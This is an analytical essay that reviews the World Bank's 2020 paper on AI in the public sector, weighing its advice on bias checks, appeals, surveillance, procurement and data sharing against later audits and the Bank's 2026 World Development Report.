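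However, human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The OECD describes "automation bias", the tendency to accept a computer's advice because it seems neutral. Caseworkers also have reason to agree with the program because they look doubly responsible if they overrule it and are wrong. Some government systems require officials to give written reasons for departing from the advice. Officials also tend to follow advice that fits their stereotypes, so a review could add to the bias it was supposed to catch. The ministry could reduce these problems by having caseworkers record their own view of a case before they see the program's recommendation.

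An applicant who is still refused needs a letter that explains the program's role, gives the main reason for the refusal and sets out how to appeal. Farooq and Sołowiej want people to be able to contest AI decisions "without delays and hurdles", but their recommendation doesn't say who should hear the appeals. Someone other than the original caseworker should hear them and have the power to reverse the decision. The ministry should also count successful appeals by group, since a cluster in one group may be the first sign that the tests missed something.

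Even if all these safeguards worked, the system could still leave people worse off. The OECD gives the example of Norway, which automated its child benefit so that most families received it without applying. The rest had to apply by hand, and this burden fell disproportionately on people with low incomes. A test for wrongful refusals would not detect this, because nobody was refused. The OECD treats exclusion as a separate risk, and the 2020 paper would have been better if it had done the same in its chapter for agencies.

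### What auditors found when they checked

The paper reproduces Australia's ethical principles as one of its examples. In February 2025, the Australian National Audit Office reported on how the tax office, one of the country's best-equipped agencies, was putting such principles into practice. The tax office's data ethics framework had been mandatory since January 2022, and it had 43 AI models of its own in use in May 2024. In August 2024, 74 percent of the models in use still had no completed ethics assessment, according to the audit report, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025).

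The auditors also looked at 14 models that the tax office had built and deployed over about ten months, and found no evidence that the office was monitoring their performance. The office had not settled who was responsible for testing and approving models, and it lacked a sufficient central overview of its AI. It had rated its risk of misusing data as higher than it was willing to accept, and expected to reduce it to an acceptable level only by 2029.

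The Australian National Audit Office examined governance, so its report does not show that any model treated a taxpayer unfairly. An unassessed model might be good, but without assessments and monitoring, the tax office would have had trouble telling which models were. The tax office accepted all seven of the auditors' recommendations, according to the Australian Taxation Office's *ATO welcomes ANAO audit report on Governance of AI* (2025), and planned to have a common system for monitoring its models by December 2026.

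Audit institutions from 12 countries, led by Israel's, found a similar pattern when they asked how prepared their governments were for AI. The *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026), published by EUROSAI, the association of Europe's state auditors, reports that 75 percent of the countries that answered had guidance on problems such as bias and privacy. Only 22 percent required developers to check public systems for bias before launch. All had a body responsible for AI regulation, but only half had published guidelines for it to apply. Just 30 percent had compulsory cybersecurity rules and training for staff on AI projects.

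These percentages rest on very few answers. The 75 percent is six countries out of eight, and the 22 percent is two out of nine. They also measure only whether a safeguard exists, so a compulsory bias check counts even if it is a bad one. Even so, the pattern is what one would expect if publishing principles is easier than running tests. The group includes Albania and North Macedonia, which borrow from the Bank, and much richer countries such as France and Switzerland.

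Neither audit measured whether a bias check or an appeal process reduces wrong decisions. The evidence so far mainly shows that governments often don't carry out the safeguards, which is a serious problem for the paper's approach because it depends on agencies doing so.

### Should governments manage the risks or avoid them?

Farooq and Sołowiej conclude that risks should be "identified and managed, rather than avoided". In a box on procurement, they explain that risks are difficult to eliminate or avoid.

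A better argument for the paper's position is that doing nothing also harms people. Human caseworkers make biased decisions too, and a slow office leaves people waiting for money they are owed. According to the World Bank's summary note, software in the UK cleared a backlog of 30,000 pension claims in two weeks, which would have taken many months by hand. The OECD lists inaction as one of five kinds of risk, and thinks governments have focused too much on preventing harm and too little on promoting useful, low-risk projects. A government that never uses AI may also find it harder to regulate companies that do.

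But the argument is strongest for jobs like the pension backlog, where staff can check the results and reverse a mistake. It is much weaker for systems that refuse benefits or pick out suspects, especially in countries with weak institutions. The paper says that compliance with privacy and civil liberties rules is "typically weak in most settings", and that the dangers of AI are greater where governance is poor. Australia's tax office could not get its own staff to complete a mandatory assessment, so a ministry with a handful of programmers seems unlikely to manage it.

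Some of the proposed remedies could make matters worse in such places. "Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector" calls for governments to set up agencies to investigate disinformation and to press social media companies to remove "propagandist" content. A government that jails its critics would use such an agency to censor them.

The advice also does not specify when governments should stop using an AI system or avoid using one at all, as later rules do. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses, such as social scoring, where a government rates people on their behaviour or personal traits. It allows AI to assess eligibility for benefits, but only with risk management, documentation and an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. Under US federal policy, as the OECD describes it, agencies must suspend a "high-impact" system that does not meet minimum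 standards, although officials can grant waivers.

The paper's introduction contains a sounder rule, that regulations on privacy, transparency and accountability "must precede the actual implementation of AI". Under that rule, a ministry without a working appeals process would not be ready to automate refusals, though it could still use software to clear a backlog in the meantime. "Managed, rather than avoided" is fine as advice to a nervous official with a harmless project, but it should appear alongside exceptions for dangerous uses, which the recommendations do not include.

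### "Zero Trust" among the opportunities

Farooq and Sołowiej do not distinguish risky uses from unacceptable ones, and this omission matters most for surveillance. In chapter 5, they warn that AI may help states infringe human rights, and cite a 2019 finding that at least 75 of 176 countries were using it for surveillance. But in chapter 2, they list "Zero Trust", the Chinese system that searches officials' finances for signs of corruption, among the opportunities, and the only drawback they mention there is that officials resented it.

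There is a case for including "Zero Trust". Officials handle public money, and many democracies require them to declare their assets, so they can expect more scrutiny than private citizens. Corruption also does great harm in poor countries. But the authors describe no independent court or appeal for officials whom the system wrongly flags. Judged by the principles in chapter 4, it appears to fail on consent and opting out, and the authors give no sign that it passes on transparency or the right to contest a decision.

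The surveillance problem has grown since 2020. The OECD cites a 2022 count that found 97 of 179 countries using AI for public surveillance, and notes that non-democratic states have driven the spread partly by selling the technology abroad. The paper should have put its warning about surveillance on the same page as "Zero Trust", because a finance minister looking for anti-corruption tools might well read chapter 2 and skip chapter 5.

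## The institutions and data systems it recommended, and the Bank's advice up to 2026

Even a harmless AI project needs usable records, a decent internet connection and staff who understand the data. In 2020 most client countries were short of these. Farooq and Sołowiej collected figures from international bodies to show the shortage.

| Measure | Poorer countries | Richer countries |
|---|---|---|
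| People who use the internet | 19 percent in the least-developed countries | 87 percent in developed countries |
| Fixed broadband subscriptions per 100 people | 11.2 in developing countries | 33.6 in developed countries |
| Data centres | 67 in 13 African countries | 1,237 in 23 Western European countries |

The paper's text puts broadband access in developing countries at 14.9 percent, but this looks like a misreading of its own chart. The chart covers developed countries, developing countries and the world, and its final values, from highest to lowest, are 33.6, 14.9 and 11.2. The world average has to lie between the figures for developed and developing countries, so it must be 14.9, which leaves 11.2 for developing countries. The figures also count subscriptions, not people with access, and a family of five may share one subscription. The error makes the gap between developed and developing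 countries look smaller than it was, so the paper's point still holds.

South Africa had 21 of the 67 African data centres, and the other 12 countries had 46 between them. This count ignores size, though, and a ministry can rent computing power abroad if its laws allow it and its connection is good enough. The shortage of skills is harder to get around. Few people in poor countries could write software, and the paper lists expertise among the biggest bottlenecks, along with good data, money and a willingness to experiment.

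Only 7 percent of government data worldwide was fully open, and computers could read only about half of all datasets. Farooq and Sołowiej treat open data as a precondition for wider use of AI, which may be true for a company building a bus timetable app. Tax audits and benefit checks, however, use records that no government should publish. For most of the paper's use cases, the bigger problem is that agencies rarely shared data with one another.

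### An AI hub for scarce staff

"Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector" recommends making the most of a few specialists by setting up an AI hub, a central unit that helps ministries with their projects, runs a laboratory for trials and finds partners in universities and companies. A tax office that needs a data scientist for six months could borrow one from the hub instead of competing with the health ministry to hire one. Neighbouring countries could also share a regional hub.

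According to the paper, Singapore, Estonia and the United Kingdom each have a central hub that carries out the AI strategy with the ministries. In Canada and the United States, the centre issues principles and guidance, and each agency builds its own systems. A hub makes more sense for a government with only a handful of people who could do the work.

However, the paper offers little evidence for hubs. Its table of central agencies covers eight countries, and only India was borrowing from the Bank at the time. Several of the bodies listed, such as Canada's CIFAR and the German Research Center for AI, mainly do or fund research. The table describes each body's intended role but gives no results.

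The paper recommends that hubs pay market salaries because specialists could otherwise leave for jobs abroad. The risk is probably real, but the paper doesn't explain how a civil service with fixed pay scales could pay a young programmer more than the head of a ministry.

### From a problem to a contract

The paper divides an AI project into six stages. Officials describe the problem without naming a technology, work out a concept with experts, and write a proposal that covers the data, the risks and the expected results. If managers approve it, the team builds a prototype and tests it, and only then develops and deploys the full system. This lets a ministry find out cheaply that an idea doesn't work. (In the paper's table of the stages, "Small and Medium Enterprises" help to build the prototype, apparently because someone expanded the abbreviation SME wrongly. The text makes clear that the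 authors mean subject matter experts, for instance the tax inspectors who know the work.)

"Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector" reproduces a checklist for deciding whether a problem needs AI. It comes from ACT-IAC, a US body that brings together government and the technology industry. Officials score 14 questions from zero to five and add up the points. A total of 18 or less means AI has little to offer, 19 to 40 means more analysis is needed, and more than 41 means there is a compelling case for using AI.

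The questions are sensible, but the scoring is flawed. Officials have to consider whether the job mainly needs simple automation, whether another technology has already solved part of the problem, and whether there is potential for bias. A high score on any of these is a reason for caution, yet it adds as many as five points in favour of AI. A project that scores three out of five on every question gets 42 points and counts as compelling. A ministry would do better to discuss the answers and ignore the total.

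An ordinary tender specifies the product in detail, which works badly when nobody yet knows what the product should be. Farooq and Sołowiej recommend publishing the problem instead and awarding small contracts to several vendors for competing trials. For example, a customs office that wants to catch undervalued imports could give three firms the same old declarations and compare how many known frauds each firm's program finds per 100 inspections. The paper illustrates Singapore's version with four imaginary suppliers. The government narrows them down to one through proposals, working prototypes and a pilot. The same process covers the full system, so the winner does not have to bid again.

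This is good advice for a government with several capable bidders and officials who can judge their work. With only one bidder, officials have nothing to compare. A loosely worded tender also gives a corrupt official more room to favour a friend. The paper includes many anti-corruption cases and should have given this risk more attention, though it does call for competition, transparency and ownership of the code.

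The Bank's project teams sometimes supported such AI trials as part of a loan or advisory work, and according to the paper, the Bank's procurement rules were flexible enough for this. The teams could call on the Bank's GovTech specialists, its innovation lab and a programme for big data.

### How a data fabric would work

Most client countries ran older computer systems that could not easily exchange data. Farooq and Sołowiej blame these data silos on poor planning, on vendors whose products don't work with anyone else's, and on agencies that protect their own authority.

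Before agencies can share records, they have to describe the same things in the same way. If the tax office identifies people by a taxpayer number and the payroll office uses names and birth dates, a program can't reliably tell whether two records belong to the same person. "Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector" recommends a data steward in each agency and a data council that sets common formats, as in Estonia.

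On top of these standards they propose a data fabric, a shared layer that connects separate government databases so that applications can draw on all of them. Suppose that an education ministry awards a contract to build a school:

1. The procurement system sends the contract to the fabric through an application programming interface (API), a standard way for one program to exchange data with another. The record includes the firm's tax number.
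2. The fabric passes the new record to a checking program as soon as it arrives.
3. The program looks up the firm's tax returns and finds that it declared no employees and almost no income last year.
4. It takes the owner's ID number from the tax record, searches the payroll, and finds that she works in the ministry's purchasing office.
5. It raises a red flag, and an auditor decides whether to investigate.

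An official who saw only one of the three systems might notice nothing odd. Like the Brazilian check on public servants, the example doesn't need machine learning, but a machine-learning program could use the same connections to look for less obvious patterns.

Farooq and Sołowiej are unclear about where the data would be kept. They write that the data "remain separate and independent", but also that the old systems should feed a "data lake", a large common store. The difference matters a lot for privacy. If each agency keeps its own records and answers specific requests, a hacker has to break into several systems. A common store of everyone's taxes, wages and medical records would be a much more tempting target, even with the access controls they include.

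The chapter on data systems also gives no cost for a data fabric. The design includes a blockchain (a shared ledger that is hard to alter), which few client countries needed. The more useful advice is that governments can build gradually, keep their old systems running and start with common standards. A country with incomplete payroll records can fix them and link two agencies without committing to a platform for the whole state.

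### Five years later, a wider gap

The World Bank's *2025 GovTech Maturity Index Update* covers many of these foundations. It uses 48 indicators for 197 economies: 17 on core systems such as payroll, tax and procurement, nine on online services, six on citizen engagement, and 16 on factors such as strategies, laws, institutions and skills. The Bank averages the scores for the four areas and sorts economies into groups from A, the most advanced, to D.

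The gap between groups A and D had widened since 2022. Richer economies generally advanced, while low-income ones went backwards. Government clouds and interoperability frameworks spread, but payroll and personnel systems suffered setbacks, mostly in countries affected by conflict or fragility. These setbacks are a problem for the 2020 plan, because a data fabric is of little use when the systems that supply its data, such as payroll, don't work.

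The index has limits as evidence. Governments in 158 of the economies answered the questions themselves, and the Bank used public information for the other 39. The Bank also improved its checks on the answers in 2025, so stricter scoring might explain part of the decline in low-income countries. Most indicators record whether systems or policies exist, and the Bank found that governments were poor at monitoring whether anyone used them.

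### What language models changed

In 2020, an AI project usually meant training a program on the government's own records, so the data work had to come first. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is already trained on a large amount of text, so it can translate, summarize and draft straight away. An official can use one today even if the tax and payroll systems will not be connected for years.

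Albania is using a language model to prepare for membership of the European Union, which requires it to align its laws with a large body of EU law. Its National Agency of Information Society has a tool built on the now outdated GPT-4. According to the World Bank's *AI Use in Public Services*, a collection of country examples, the tool translates EU acts into Albanian, looks for gaps and contradictions in Albanian law, drafts new provisions and produces compliance tables.

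The translations are reportedly over 95 percent accurate, but the Bank doesn't explain how accuracy was measured. If the figure is the share of sentences translated correctly, a 400-sentence act could contain almost 20 faulty ones. Translating "must" as "may" can turn a duty into an option, so lawyers would still have to read everything. The main outcome so far is that 421 of the 656 officials invited to training have completed it. The tool may well save a lot of time, but the Bank gives no figure for this.

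A judge in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais wrote a searchable library of instructions for ChatGPT and similar tools, which is a cheaper way to use language models. The World Bank says one type of ruling that used to take two hours to draft now takes 43 seconds. That figure cannot include the time the judge still needs to study the case and check the draft.

Neither project needed a data fabric. Language models can also help with the data work by turning scanned pages into tables. The World Bank's flagship annual report, *World Development Report 2026*, cites a study in which this cost a fiftieth as much as traditional outsourcing, and the share of tables with structural errors fell from 61.4 percent to 0.35 percent. But a fraud check across agencies still depends on accurate records that a program can match.

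In a survey of 60 economies for the 2026 report, 44 percent of governments' internal use of AI was informal, with individual officials using it for ad hoc tasks, according to the World Bank's September 2026 blog post *How are governments using AI?* Poor or missing data was among the most common barriers at every income level. The Bank had approached 129 economies, and those that replied may well be the ones most interested in AI.

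According to the World Bank's 2026 report, none of the low-income governments in the survey provided official AI tools for their staff. Officials who want to use AI have to use publicly available services, and may paste in tax records or court files that should not leave the government. The 2020 paper's risk framework concentrated on attackers and did not cover this kind of leak.

### The World Development Report 2026

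The Bank's tone had changed by the time it launched the report in August 2026. In 2020 Olowo-Okere had warned that there were no shortcuts. Indermit Gill, the Bank's chief economist, now said that "AI has thrown developing economies a lifeline, and they should seize it", as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *World Bank Calls on Developing Countries to Embrace AI for Better Governance* (2026). The reasoning is that AI can supply some of the expertise of doctors, farm advisers and tax specialists, who would take decades to train.

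The World Bank distinguishes between adopting existing tools, adapting them to local conditions, and "advancing" AI by building new models from scratch. The biggest US AI companies expected to spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026 alone, so few countries can compete with them. The Bank's advice to a government agency depends on how ready it is:

| State of the agency | Adopt | Adapt | Advance |
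|---|---|---|---|
| Partly on paper, with weak oversight | Start here | Targeted pilots | Not recommended |
| Established digital systems and some oversight | Feasible | Start here | Only in rare cases |
| Well-connected data and strong controls | Feasible | The default for many valuable uses | Selected strategic projects |

This is more practical than the 2020 paper's plan for a whole-of-government system, because a country's tax office may be ready for things that its local clinics are not.

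Part of the case for adapting tools is that some imported ones failed. A British model for sorting suspected COVID-19 patients did much worse on data from Viet Nam, where the patients were different. In Nigeria, a tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. A government can often avoid such problems by adding local data, languages and rules to an open model, which anyone may download and modify. A programme in Singapore for Southeast Asian languages began by training its own models, but switched to customizing open ones when better ones appeared.

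The Bank especially favors "small AI", which does a narrow job or runs on modest equipment. One example is Rori, a mathematics tutor in Ghana that works by text message on basic phones. Students who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a year of extra learning, at a cost of about $5 per student. This would be very good value if other countries could repeat the result.

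Results this good are rare, partly because few researchers have looked for them. A review for the report found 9,762 studies of AI in digital health, of which only 17 had causal evidence from low-resource settings about health, quality of care or efficiency. Adapting a tool doesn't guarantee success. In Bangladesh, a model that researchers trained on local phone records to find poor households had an error rate about 20 percent higher than that of a conventional means test. The advice to adapt is sensible, but a ministry should compare any new tool with its existing method. In the Bank's survey, 80 percent of low- and lower-middle-income governments had only basic ways of evaluating AI, or none.

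The Bank also now gives much more attention to what happens after launch. The six stages in the 2020 paper end with deployment, although the procurement guidelines mention testing over a system's lifetime. In the 2026 report, the Bank treats AI as a running cost that needs a permanent team and budget, because a model gets less accurate as laws, prices and people's behaviour change. For example, a fraud detector trained before a tax reform may keep flagging firms for patterns that have become normal.

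It also warns that a cheap pilot can tie a government to a vendor before any formal contract. The vendor's system accumulates settings, corrections and connections to other software, so switching means starting again. This complicates the 2020 advice, which relied on small trials to keep options open. The Bank recommends applying procurement rules from the first pilot and insisting that the government can take its data and records to another supplier.

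### What the Bank kept and what it dropped

The World Bank still gives much of its 2020 advice, such as starting with a problem, testing on a small scale, sharing data between agencies and keeping people in charge. It still recommends a version of the AI hub, now digital teams with authority over purchases, but no longer expects them to attract the best researchers. In the Bank's view, governments can't match private salaries for such people and rarely need to. They need staff who know how an office works, can test a vendor's claims and can keep a system running.

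The chapter on governments as users of AI no longer includes the data fabric or the blockchain. The Bank now recommends "digital public infrastructure", a set of shared components such as digital identity, electronic payments and data exchange, which countries can build one at a time. One of its models for data exchange is X-Road, which Estonia, Finland and Iceland own and operate jointly. The Bank prefers to leave data with the agencies that hold it if they have capable staff, and otherwise suggests a more centralized design. This is a better answer to the question that Farooq and Sołowiej left open.

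The overlap does not prove that the 2020 paper influenced the Bank's later advice. The same chapter does not cite it, and the paper had taken much of its own procurement advice from the World Economic Forum and Singapore. Outside the Bank, ODI borrowed the paper's definition of AI and Rangott discussed its Brazilian case, but there seems to be no public record of a government setting up an AI hub or a data fabric because of it.
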